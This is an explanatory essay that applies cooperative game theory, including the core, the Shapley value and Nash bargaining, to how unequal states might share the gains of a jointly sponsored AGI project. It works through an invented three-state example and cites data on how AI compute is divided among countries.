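# Side Payments and the Division of Gains Among Unequal States in a Joint AGI Project

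## What a joint AGI project would divide, and among whom

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people do. Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it. Some researchers and campaigners think governments should build it together instead. A joint AGI project is one that several governments sponsor, pay for and oversee.

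The states that might take part are very unequal. One or two have most of the computers, laboratories and money. A few others host factories that everyone else depends on. The rest have researchers, savings and customers, but could not build AGI alone. If a joint project succeeded, the gains to divide would be very large, and each state would compare its share with what it could have had by staying out. A state whose share was smaller than that could leave or refuse to sign in the first place.

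### The proposals

One of the most concrete plans is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the research organisation Forethought that includes a draft treaty. Forethought compares a project run by several democracies with a project run by the US government alone, regulated private companies and a project under the United Nations. Its main worry about the US-only project is that whoever controls AGI might be able to set up a dictatorship. In a multinational project, partner countries would insist on safeguards against this because they would fear for themselves. Forethought also argues in a companion note that, if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to reach AGI could become a de facto world government, so it should belong to more than one country. It concedes that a multinational project would be more bureaucratic, might fall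 behind competitors and would have more places from which secrets could leak, and it favours the idea only tentatively.

Proposals come in roughly three kinds. In a US-led club, the US builds AGI with chosen allies. In Forethought's version, the founders are the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries from the chip supply chain, and the US holds a little over half the equity. In a middle-power club, countries other than the US and China pool their resources to build their own frontier models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) lists this among the options now under discussion. A global body would include both superpowers. One campaign seeking grants on the funding site Manifund calls for a treaty process that brings in the US and China, and for a public AI laboratory with a budget of several hundred billion dollars.

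*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes leaving the work to companies instead of a government project, and encouraging people all over the world to buy shares in those companies. That would spread some of the same gains, and a country whose citizens can buy the shares has less reason to pay for a seat in a joint project.

### Who holds what

Compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, is divided very unequally. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running set of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, and about 18% in the rest of the world. The gap is widening. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported from Epoch AI's figures that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of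 2026. China's share is higher, about 18%, when measured by number of chips, but its chips are weaker.

Most American allies have very little AI computing power. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) report in *The Compute Coalition* that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to contain less computing power than a single site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana. They found no major publicly known cluster in Australia, Italy or South Korea. In August, Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China has three of the world's sixty or so largest AI data centres, including those under construction.

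Compute can also be counted by owner instead of location. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a machine's location may not determine who uses it, since customers can rent it from abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes more than 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), with Google alone owning about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting chips they rented overseas or chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's middle estimate for the smuggled chips is the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, which would be about a third of China's total. The range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the figure is rough.

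The leading laboratories are just as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) names the five developers that probably have the most compute, all of which belong to American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the world's working supply, and the five together probably had less than half. Outside the US, only China has a comparable number of serious developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable new models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, with one each from Britain, France and Canada. Because the notable models are picked by hand, the ratio is more informative than the totals.

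Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the 2026 data-centre spending of the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, or about 2% of US GDP, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. Nearly all of this is private. Stanford HAI counts $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the US in 2025, compared with roughly $20.4 billion in government contracts and grants in total from 2013 to 2024. Most of the American compute and capital for AI therefore belongs to private firms, and Washington would have to get them to contribute. Foreign investors also fund American data centres without any treaty. SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi are partners in Stargate, which, according to Stanford HAI, plans to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres by 2029.

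Talent is spread more widely, and researchers move between countries. According to Stanford HAI, the US still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. TIME, citing an analysis of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reported that China produces far more top researchers than the US. Many of them work in the US, though the share working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022.

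The country that leads in every other area depends on others for chip-making. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Forethought also counts the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as essential to the supply chain. The Dutch firm ASML, for example, makes lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Further upstream, China has some 90% of the rare earths that chip-making requires, as Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, noted in October. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the full chain into 14 layers and 137 positions, and separate the positions a country's firms hold from those on its soil. Swiss-based companies have links to nine positions, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnam-based companies have links to one, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. Liu and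 Turobov caution that neither kind of link establishes that the government controls anything.

States fall into three rough types. A leader might plausibly reach AGI without partners, which describes the United States and perhaps China. A chokepoint holder hosts a stage of the chip supply chain with so few suppliers that it could block everyone else. A laggard has neither advantage, though it may be rich and well educated. The types overlap. The Netherlands is a laggard in compute and a chokepoint holder in lithography, and China is a leader with a chokepoint in rare earths. A project may also exclude an important chokepoint holder from its founding members. Forethought leaves Taiwan off its list of founders to make China more likely to join, which would leave the narrowest stage of the supply chain outside the founding group.

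### Where a gain could come from

The worth of a group of states is the total net gain it can secure by working together. The surplus is the whole group's worth minus what its members could get outside it. A joint project makes sense only if there is a surplus.

The most obvious gain to divide is pooled compute. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. But by Epoch AI's figures, the United States has 72% of the chips and other countries outside China have 18%, so adding those countries' chips would enlarge the American stock by only about a quarter. Merging the American stock would do far more, since it is roughly five to seven times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The United States could therefore get most of the benefit of pooling existing chips without a foreign partner, if it can get its own companies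 to cooperate.

Allies might speed up the building of the next round of data centres. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy built a financial model of data centre costs and found that the time it takes to get a site running matters more than electricity prices or tax breaks. A one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American facility more than $500 million over its life. Such a delay moves the US from the top two in their ranking of countries to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. They argue that a coalition of democracies that pooled sites, power, capital and suppliers would be stronger than any one of its members.

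A second source of gains is avoiding duplicate work. Rival laboratories pay separately for similar experiments and training runs, which a joint project would pay for once. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, when even a leader might welcome help paying for it. But rivals also try different things, and Forethought lists reduced innovation among the risks of centralising the work.

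A leader that brings the chip-making countries into the project could get priority when chips are scarce, and firm orders from several governments might persuade ASML and TSMC to risk expanding faster. Members could also open their markets to the project's products, which would give it more customers and a more reliable income than a leader selling abroad alone, which other governments could shut out.

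The remaining source of gains is that states that would otherwise race can slow down when something looks dangerous if they work together. This gain is the hardest to value and could be the largest. Forethought puts great weight on being able to halt work, even if only for months at a time. How much that matters depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is and on whether the project reduces racing. Forethought raises the possibility that a project without China would make the race worse. Bigger training runs would also bring AGI sooner.

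These are conjectures about value, and none has been measured. The data centre model comes closest to a measurement, but it estimates the price of a facility rather than the value of an alliance.

### The terms, and a three-state example

A state's outside option is what it can get by staying out of the project or leaving it. For most countries today, this means buying access to American models, and the events of 2026 have made that look less safe. In June the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its most advanced models, then lifted the restriction. Winter-Levy treats the episode as an early sign of stricter regimes. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, takes the bleaker view that other countries were collateral damage of an argument inside the United States. A worse outside option makes a state more willing to join and to accept a small share.

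A side payment is a transfer that brings a state into the project or keeps it there. It can be money, equity, contracts, access to models or rights over decisions. The simplest theory of how to share gains assumes transferable utility, meaning that states can pass gains between them one for one, as they nearly can with cash. If the project is worth 20 more to one state than to another, the first can pay the second 10 to make their gains equal. Influence over an AGI, or safety from a neighbour that has one, has no agreed cash value, but the assumption makes the arithmetic possible and is the place to start.

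The arithmetic is easiest to follow with three imaginary states: a leader, a chip state and a partner. The leader has the laboratories, most of the compute and deep capital markets. The chip state hosts a stage of chip production that the leader cannot easily replace. The partner lags in AI but has money, customers, researchers and sites for data centres. The table gives the value of every group they could form.

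| Group | Worth | Gain over its members acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 60 | 0 |
| Chip state | 10 | 0 |
| Partner | 10 | 0 |
| Leader and chip state | 90 | 20 |
| Leader and partner | 75 | 5 |
| Chip state and partner | 25 | 5 |
| All three | 100 | 20 |

These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of the value of AGI or the strength of any real country. The units could be billions of dollars a year or anything else that states can transfer to one another. As a simplification, the table gives each group a single worth regardless of what the states outside it do.

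The leader is worth 60 alone and the other two are worth 25 together, so the leader adds 75 to the full project, which is worth 100. The chip state adds 30 when it joins the leader alone, because the leader then has a secure supply of chips, and 25 when it joins the leader and partner. The partner adds 15 when it joins the leader alone, but only 10 when the chip state is already in the project, because the chip state already supplies some of what the partner offers, such as extra money and customers.

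The three states would have a total of 80 if they acted separately and 100 if they acted together, so the surplus is 20. The leader and the chip state could produce the same gain of 20 without the partner. The partner adds 10 to the full project, as much as it would have alone.

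## The core: is there a division that no group of states would reject?

Suppose the leader, the chip state and the partner want to build AGI together, and someone proposes a way to share the project's value of 100. Each state will compare its share with what it could make alone. The leader and the chip state will also compare their combined share with the 90 they could make without the partner. So a proposal can leave every state better off than it would be alone and still fail, because two of the three would rather leave together.

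The core is the set of divisions that no group of states could improve on by acting alone. Donald Gillies brought the idea into game theory in the 1950s, though the economist Francis Edgeworth had worked on something similar in 1881. Write N for the set of all the states, v(S) for the worth of a group S, and x(S) for the total that the members of S receive. A division is in the core if it meets two conditions:

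- x(N) = v(N), so the states share out the whole worth and no more.
- x(S) ≥ v(S) for every group S.

If some group S receives less than v(S), its members could leave, earn v(S) together and share it so that each did better. Game theorists say that such a group blocks the division. Blocking depends on transferable utility, because the members must be able to pay one another until all of them are better off. Garrido-Merchán (2026) writes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* that the core concerns what each player "could insist on", which may differ from what it contributes.

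### The core of the three-state example

Three states can form seven groups. All three together must receive exactly 100, and each of the other six groups has a minimum. Because the total is fixed, a minimum for one group also sets a maximum for the states outside it.

| Group | Must receive at least | Leaves at most |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 60 | 40 for the chip state and partner |
| Chip state | 10 | 90 for the leader and partner |
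| Partner | 10 | 90 for the leader and chip state |
| Leader and chip state | 90 | 10 for the partner |
| Leader and partner | 75 | 25 for the chip state |
| Chip state and partner | 25 | 75 for the leader |

The partner must get at least 10, since it can make that alone. If it got more than 10, the leader and the chip state would be left with less than the 90 they can make together without it, so they would reject the division. Its share is therefore exactly 10.

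The chip state can get at most 25, because the leader and the partner could make 75 without it. It could make only 10 alone, but 25 with the partner. The partner is getting 10, so the chip state must get at least 15 or the two of them will leave.

The leader and the chip state then have 90 to share. If the chip state gets 15, the leader gets 75, and if it gets 25, the leader gets 65. The leader's solo worth of 60 has no effect on the answer, because the leader always gets more than that.

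The core is thus the line of divisions from 75, 15 and 10 (for the leader, chip state and partner) to 65, 25 and 10. A division more generous to the partner, such as 70, 15 and 15, is outside the core. It leaves the leader and the chip state better off than they would be alone, but it gives them 85 in total, and they could get 90 together without the partner.

The partner affects the result even though it gains nothing. If it had no deal to offer the chip state, the chip state's minimum would fall from 15 to 10. An auction in Alparslan-Gök's *Lecture Notes on Cooperative Game Theory* works the same way. A seller owns something worth 120 to one buyer and 80 to another. In the core, the first buyer gets it for a price between 80 and 120, and the second buyer gains nothing, but the second buyer's bid keeps the price from dropping below 80.

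A laggard can do worse still if another laggard offers the same thing. In the standard example, which Garrido-Merchán also uses, two people each own a left glove, a third owns the only right glove, and only a pair has any value. The core gives everything to the owner of the right glove. If either left-glove owner were getting anything, the right-glove owner could offer the other one slightly less. Two countries that both offered the project land and electricity would be in the same position as the left-glove owners if the project needed only one of them.

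### When a core exists

Olga Bondareva (1963) and Lloyd Shapley (1967) independently found an exact test for whether the core is non-empty. Suppose each state can divide its year among several groups. If all of a group's members give it a third of their time, it runs for a third of the year and produces a third of its worth. The core is non-empty exactly when no such timetable produces more than v(N), the worth of all the states working together all year. *Game Theory for Signal Processing in Networks* (2015) explains the theorem in these terms.

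In symbols, give each group S a weight λ(S) of zero or more, so that for every state the weights of the groups it belongs to add up to 1. The core is non-empty if and only if, for every such set of weights,

Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N).

Any division in the core satisfies x(S) ≥ v(S) for every group S. When each of these conditions is multiplied by its group's weight and the results are added, each state's share counts exactly once, so the left side equals x(N), which is v(N). A division in the core therefore guarantees the inequality. The converse, that the inequality guarantees a core, is harder to prove. According to *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025), Bondareva used the duality theory of linear programming and Shapley used convex cones.

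With three states, there are only three kinds of timetable to check: all three work alone, one works alone while the other two work as a pair, or each of the three pairs works together for half the year. If merging never loses value, the first two cannot beat all three working together, so only the half-year pairs matter. The core is therefore non-empty when the worths of the three pairs add up to at most twice the worth of all three together. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) derives this condition for any three players whose mergers lose nothing.

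In the example, the pairs are worth 90, 75 and 25, which add up to 190. This is less than 200, twice the value of the whole group, so there is a core. The difference of 10 is also the width of the range over which the leader and the chip state can bargain.

For a real project, the hard part would be estimating what each group of states could achieve on its own. Forethought's founding group has nine members, who could form 511 groups. Given the worth of each group, a computer could check for a core almost instantly. But somebody would first have to estimate, for example, what Japan, Canada and Germany could achieve in AI without the other six, and then do the same for hundreds of other combinations.

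### Does a strong leader empty the core?

A common worry is that a state able to build AGI by itself has no reason to share, so no division would keep it in. Suppose the leader's worth alone rises from 60 to 70. The worth of the leader and the partner together must then rise from 75 to at least 80, because each could still act alone. Suppose it rises to exactly 80 and all other values stay the same.

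Some divisions remain in the core, so all three states can still agree. The leader must now get at least 70, and it can still get at most 75, because the chip state and the partner could make 25 without it. The chip state can now get at most 20, because the leader and the partner could make 80 without it. The leader's better outside option therefore narrows the chip state's range from between 15 and 25 to between 15 and 20, while the partner still gets 10.

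If the leader's solo worth rises further, to 75, only one division remains, with 75 for the leader and 15 and 10 for the others. Above 75 there is none. At 80, the leader alone and the other two as a pair would make a total of 105, more than the 100 from a joint project. The core is empty in such cases because the joint project destroys value, so the states should not want it.

This holds for any three states. Raising one state's solo worth cannot empty the core if the worths of its pairs rise only as far as they must and merging still loses nothing. Suppose that only the leader–partner pair has to rise, to the leader's solo worth plus the partner's. The three pair worths then add up to the total of two sums: the leader–chip state pair plus the partner alone, and the chip state–partner pair plus the leader alone. Neither sum can exceed the worth of all three states together, because each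 is a split of the same three states. The pairs therefore total at most twice that worth, so the core is not empty. The same limit holds if both of the leader's pairs have to rise, because the chip state and the partner are worth at least as much together as apart.

Competition between pairs can empty the core. If the leader's solo worth returns to 60, the leader–partner pair's worth rises to 85 and the chip state–partner pair's rises to 30, merging still never loses value. But the pairs' worths now add up to 205, which is more than 200, so the core is empty.

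| | Original | Stronger leader | Stronger rival pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader alone | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Leader and chip state | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Leader and partner | 75 | 80 | 85 |
| Chip state and partner | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| Sum of the pairs (limit 200) | 190 | 195 | 205 |
| Leader's share | 65 to 75 | 70 to 75 | no core |
| Chip state's share | 15 to 25 | 15 to 20 | no core |
| Partner's share | 10 | 10 | no core |

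With these numbers, the partner can get at most 10, the chip state at most 15 and the leader at most 70. These limits add up to 95, but there are 100 to divide, so under any division at least one pair can do better by leaving.

The bargaining can go in a circle even though every offer makes both of its parties better off. Suppose the leader and the chip state agree to work together and take 72 and 18. The partner, left with 10, offers the leader 74 and keeps 11 of the 85 they can make together. The chip state, now left with 10, offers the partner 13 and keeps 17 of their 30. The leader, now left with 60, offers the chip state 18 again and keeps 72, which returns all three to the original division.

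No agreement is stable in this version, even though the leader is weaker than in the version where its solo worth is 70, because each state has become easier to replace. The leader–partner pair might be worth 85 if the partner built its own chip factories. The chip state–partner pair might be worth 30 if the two could run a respectable AI project without the leader. The states concerned could sensibly want these changes, but together the changes would make the three-way project harder to sustain.

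When the core is empty, people in laboratory experiments still reach agreements, but usually ones that leave someone out. In *Equal division among the few* (Funaki, Sol and Willinger, 2025), groups of three bargained repeatedly, with new groupmates each time, in a game with an empty core. More than 86% of the coalitions that formed were pairs. Participants often proposed three-way deals in the early rounds, and others often turned them down. The usual split was equal, and it became more common over time. All three players had the same strength, so the results don't show which pair would form among unequal states. But they suggest that when a broad project has an empty core, a smaller group of states will probably go ahead without the others.

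Even when the core is empty, some division may come close to satisfying every group. The least core is the set of divisions that make the largest shortfall of any group as small as possible. *Flow Games with Public Arcs* (2026) formulates the problem of finding it as a linear programme. In the example with strong rival pairs, the least core is one division, about 71.7, 16.7 and 11.7, and every pair gets about 1.7 less than it could make by leaving. If leaving cost a pair more than that, for instance because it had to spend a year rebuilding a laboratory, nobody would leave. The project could also hold together if it were worth 102.5 instead of 100.

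### Two states that could each go it alone

Such a division is harder to find when two states have strong solo options, as the United States and China might. If only those two were involved, a core would exist exactly when merging loses no value, as *Encouraging the grand coalition in convex cooperative games* (2007) notes for two-player games.

Suppose one leader could get 55 alone and the other 45. If a joint project is worth 100, the only division in the core is 55 and 45, and neither state gains by joining. If the project is worth 95, because of bureaucracy or because rival teams would have tried more ideas, the core is empty. Adding other members helps only if they make the project more valuable. In a project worth 110, the two leaders would have to get at least 100 between them, and the chip states and laggards would share at most the remaining 10.

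A project between two such states therefore has to create something that neither can get alone. The largest such gain may be avoiding a race. Suppose that racing, through accidents, sabotage and hurried work, lowers the first leader's solo worth from 65 to 55 and the second's from 55 to 45. A joint project that ended the race would be worth 120 even if its research were no better than what the two did separately. The first leader could then get anything from 55 to 75 and the second anything from 45 to 65. Here each state's solo worth depends on what the other does, which the simple table of worths cannot show, so this case needs the partition function described later.

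Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the race between the United States and China. In the simplest version, both countries grow fastest if both cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Adding shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that escapes human control, could create the conditions for cooperation.

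Root's simplest game has a large surplus, since mutual cooperation beats mutual sabotage. If the two governments could sign a contract and be sure that both would keep it, the core would contain many possible divisions of that surplus. They sabotage each other because they have no such contract.

### One indispensable state

In some games one player is so important that nobody else can achieve anything without it. Muto and colleagues named these big boss games in 1988. Guardiola and Meca (2025), in *The Shapley value and the strength of weak players in Big Boss*, give three conditions:

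- Adding a member never lowers a group's worth.
- Any group without the boss is worth nothing.
- If several weak players leave together, the loss is at least as large as the sum of the losses from each leaving separately.

A big boss game always has a core. It consists of the divisions that give each weak player between zero and its marginal contribution, which is the amount by which the total would shrink if that player alone left, and give the boss the rest. At the centre of the core, every weak player gets half of its marginal contribution. The Shapley value, an average of contributions explained in the next section, usually gives the boss less than this central division does.

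The three-state example is almost a big boss game when each group is measured by what it gains over its members' solo worths. The leader is not quite indispensable, because the chip state and the partner gain 5 together without it. If that pair were worth 20 instead of 25, it would gain nothing, and the leader would be a true boss. The chip state could then get anything from 10 to 25, the partner would still get 10, and the leader would get 65 to 80. The central division would give the leader 72.5, the chip state 17.5 and the partner 10.

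The weak players do best by bargaining together. In the original example, the chip state and the partner can get at most 35 between them, because the leader can threaten to make a deal with one and leave out the other. If they committed to join together or not at all, the leader's only alternative would be to go alone, which is worth 60, and they could get up to 40.

Larger projects do not help weak members either. *Monotonic Allocation Schemes in Clan Games*, by Voorneveld, Tijs and Grahn, describes games in which weak members add less and less as the group grows. It gives ways of sharing the gains in which the indispensable members' shares rise with each newcomer and the weak members' shares fall. A laggard in a project like this has a reason to oppose letting in more laggards.

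Having an indispensable player does not always guarantee these results. *Least cores in energy community games* (2025) points out that a game with a veto player can still fail the third condition above, in which case the simple formula for the core need not apply. In some other games, a group either wins everything or gets nothing, as might happen if only the first AGI mattered. *Computing the Least-core and Nucleolus for Threshold Cardinality Matching Games* (2014) states that these games have a core only if some player belongs to every winning group, and that players without this veto power get zero.

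Stef Tijs, a Dutch game theorist whose lectures Alparslan-Gök wrote up, once helped three firms that wanted to share lorries for container transport out of Rotterdam. One of them had developed an excellent route-planning program. Tijs and colleagues modelled the arrangement as a big boss game for the first two or three years, after which the other firms might have a good program of their own, and as a more equal game from then on. The firms were cooperating within a month, using an average of three standard solutions. Two years later, at about the time Tijs and colleagues had expected the program owner's advantage to end, the owner split from the other two firms, which stayed together.

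Among the democracies, the United States is close to being a big boss in AI today because it holds most of the compute. But if its allies expect to catch up, they may prefer a short agreement, or one that provides for renegotiating the shares, to a permanent division based on this year's imbalance.

### Objections to using the core

The core does not determine which stable division the states will agree on. In the three-state example, any division from 75, 15 and 10 to 65, 25 and 10 is stable. The bargaining procedure can strongly affect which one they reach. Garrido-Merchán works through a well-known model in which two sides take turns making offers and the amount at stake shrinks with every refusal. If each refusal halves the amount, whoever makes the first offer gets two thirds. If each refusal reduces it by only 1%, they get 50.25%. Of the 10 that the leader and the chip state are contesting,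 the side that offers first would get 6.7 in the first case and about 5 in the second.

Defenders of the core reply that it is meant only to rule divisions out. A division outside the core gives some group a reason to walk away, no matter who speaks first or how long the talks last. That is useful to know before the talks begin, although real bargainers do not always notice their best alternative. *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining Experiment* (Shinoda and Funaki, 2025) tested whether the existence of a core affects which coalitions people form, and concluded that bargainers ignore the weakest one. If states did the same, the chip state in the example would lose the protection of its possible deal with the partner, and its minimum would drop from 15 to 10.

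Another objection is that the core can leave a laggard with no gain. The partner joins a project worth 100 and gets only the 10 it already had, which its government would struggle to justify to voters. But the core is not a test of fairness. The partner gains nothing because it adds exactly 10 to the project, so any larger payment has to come out of what the leader and the chip state could make without it. They may still choose to give it more. A payment of 12 would leave them 2 worse off in total, a small loss if they value its participation for reasons the table leaves out.

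If those reasons are real, they belong in the table. Suppose the partner's markets or political support made the full project worth 105. The partner could then get up to 15. A laggard that wants a better share therefore does best by finding something only it can add.

There is also some evidence that strong players take less than they could. Lu and Stancsics (2024) had one strong player and two weak ones bargain freely. The strong player's power raised its payoff only when it could credibly threaten to leave one of the weak players out. Even then the payoffs were much more equal than theory predicts. Many groups split the money evenly, and participants often appealed to fairness. Governments that answer to taxpayers may be less generous than people sharing out an experimenter's money.

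The most serious objection is that the core assumes binding agreements. States can break treaties, and no court can make the United States hand over a share of AGI. Without binding agreements, promises to stay are less reliable, but threats to leave are also weaker, because a group that leaves must rely on its members' promises too. The chip state can insist on 15 only if it trusts its partner to honour their alternative deal. A project with no core under binding agreements could therefore survive without them.

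Whether a group of states would reject a division depends partly on what the remaining members do after it leaves. Eyckmans and Tulkens (2005), in *Optimal and Stable International Climate Agreements*, show this with a model of climate policy in six regions. A worldwide agreement leaves China and the rest of the developing world worse off unless they receive payments. With payments from the United States, Japan, the European Union and the former Soviet Union, no country or group of countries can do better by leaving. But this holds only if everyone believes that the whole agreement would collapse when a member left. If the others would carry on, a country might prefer to leave and benefit from their emissions cuts without contributing.

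States would also have to sign before they knew what AGI was worth. Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games*, study contracts that specify in advance what each player gets in each possible future. If all the players agree on the probabilities, a contract is in the core when every group's expected share is at least its expected worth. The numbers in the three-state example can then be read as averages. But a contract that meets this condition can still give a group less than its worth in one particular future, and the group will want to leave if that future arrives.

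## Shapley value and Nash bargaining: paying for contribution or for the power to walk away

The core of the three-state example still leaves open how the leader and the chip state would divide 10. Two rules from the early 1950s each pick a single division. Lloyd Shapley's rule pays a state for what it adds to the groups it could join. John Nash's rule starts from what each state would have if the talks failed, then divides whatever an agreement adds.

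### The Shapley value

If the states joined the project one at a time, each could receive whatever its arrival added. If the leader goes first, it gets its solo worth of 60. The chip state then raises the total to 90 and gets 30, and the partner raises it to 100 and gets 10. If the chip state went first, it would get only 10. Because the order matters so much, the Shapley value averages what each state gets over every possible order.

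| Order of joining | Leader | Chip state | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, chip state, partner | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Leader, partner, chip state | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Chip state, leader, partner | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Chip state, partner, leader | 75 | 10 | 15 |
| Partner, leader, chip state | 65 | 25 | 10 |
| Partner, chip state, leader | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| Average (rounded) | 69.2 | 19.2 | 11.7 |

For n states, the share of state i is

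φ(i) = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out state i, and s is the number of members in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before state i. With three states, the fractions are 1/3 for arriving first, 1/6 for arriving after one particular state and 1/3 for arriving last. The leader's share is therefore 60/3 + 80/6 + 65/6 + 75/3, or 69.2.

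Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The states share out the whole worth.
- Two states that add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- A state that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If the states run two separate projects, each state's total is the sum of what it would get from each.

The last and least obvious condition means that no state can gain by insisting that the research programme and the data centres be treated as one package instead of two.

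Compared with working alone, the leader and the chip state each gain 9.2 and the partner gains 1.7. The leader and the chip state gain the same amount because they are interchangeable apart from their solo worth. Working together gives them a joint gain of 20, and either one working with the partner produces a joint gain of 5. The leader's greater size affects its share only through its solo worth.

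### Nash bargaining

Nash (1950) described a bargaining problem by the outcomes the parties could agree on and the payoffs they would get without an agreement, which together form the threat point. His solution is the outcome with the largest product of gains over the threat point. If the threat point is the three solo worths, the states choose shares that add up to 100 and maximise

(leader's share − 60) × (chip state's share − 10) × (partner's share − 10).

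The three gains must add up to 20, and the product of three numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each state therefore gains 6.7, and the shares are 66.7, 16.7 and 16.7. The product of the gains is about 296, compared with about 140 for the Shapley shares and zero for any division in the core, where the partner gains nothing.

Nash also derived his rule from four conditions. The agreement must leave no gain unclaimed, and parties in identical positions must get the same payoff. The units each party uses to measure its payoff must not affect the outcome. Removing options the parties did not choose must not change their choice. Nash proved the result for two parties. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) extends it to any number of parties and lets groups threaten to leave.

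### Why the laggard prefers Nash, and why neither division is stable

| | Leader | Chip state | Partner | Leader and chip state together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 69.2 | 19.2 | 11.7 | 88.3 |
| Nash solution | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| Core | 65 to 75 | 15 to 25 | 10 | 90 |

The leader and the chip state can secure 90 without the partner. Both rules give the two of them less than that, so they have a reason to leave. The Shapley value gives them 1.7 too little because it credits the partner with 15 in the orders where it joins second, after the leader or the chip state, although it adds only 10 to the full project. The Nash solution gives them 6.7 too little because it treats the partner's signature as just as necessary as the leader's, although the other two could make the same gain of 20 without it.

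The partner gets 5 more under Nash bargaining than under the Shapley value, and each of the others gets 2.5 less. A laggard usually has little to contribute but can refuse to sign as easily as anyone else, so it does better under Nash bargaining, which rewards each state for agreeing to join.

Shapley shares often fall outside the core. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) analyze an auction like the one described earlier, with one seller and two possible buyers. If the buyers value the object at 120 and 80, the lower bidder gets nothing in the core but 13.3 under the Shapley value.

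One repair is to apply Nash's product only to divisions that no group would reject. In a survey of research linking bargaining procedures to their outcomes, Serrano (2020) reports that Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel derived a version of this rule from a model in which coalitions bargain over time. Their version selects the division in the core with the largest product of payoffs. In the example, that division is 65, 25 and 10, which returns the partner to its solo worth.

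Ray and Vohra reach a result much better for the partner by asking how a breakaway group would divide its own gains. If the leader and the chip state left and followed Nash's rule, they would get 70 and 20. Both would want to leave only if each were getting less than that, so the project needs to satisfy just one of them. In the example, their solution allows either 70, 15 and 15 or 65, 20 and 15 for the leader, the chip state and the partner, so the partner gets 15 either way. This depends on the breakaway pair being unable to agree on any other split. If the leader and the chip state were getting 70 and 15, they could leave and take 72 and 18, which would be better for both. Ray and Vohra exclude that deal because they require every group to follow the same rule as the whole project. Governments planning to leave a treaty might not follow it.

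### Patience and bargaining weights

Nash assumed that the parties were equally skilled bargainers and left out how they would bargain. Ariel Rubinstein (1982) modelled the bargaining process with the game of alternating offers from the previous section. Suppose a payoff one round later is worth a fraction δ of the same payoff now, and let x be the share a side gets when it proposes. The other side could refuse and propose in the next round, which is worth δx now, so the proposer must offer δx and keeps the rest. This means x = 1 − δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ). If delay reduces the payoff's value only slightly, δ is close to 1 and each side gets about half.

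The more patient side gets more. When the sides can reply to each other almost immediately, each gets a share proportional to the rate at which delay reduces the gain's value to the other. Suppose the leader and the chip state bargain over their joint gain of 20, and a year's delay reduces the gain's value by 5% for the leader and 15% for the chip state. The leader gets three quarters of the gain, or 15, and the chip state gets 5.

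Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) added the risk that an outside event ends the talks. This risk affects both sides alike, so it makes their shares more equal. If the talks in this example had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, the leader's share of the gain would fall from 75% to 62.5%. If the risk of collapse mattered far more than delay, the two sides would split the gain almost equally, as in Nash's original solution.

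These unequal splits are versions of Nash's solution with bargaining weights. The weighted solution maximizes the product of the sides' gains, each raised to the power of that side's weight. With transferable utility, each side then gets a share of the surplus proportional to its weight. Either side might have the larger weight in talks about AGI. The United States can wait if it is far ahead, but it may be in more of a hurry than the laggards if a rival is close behind.

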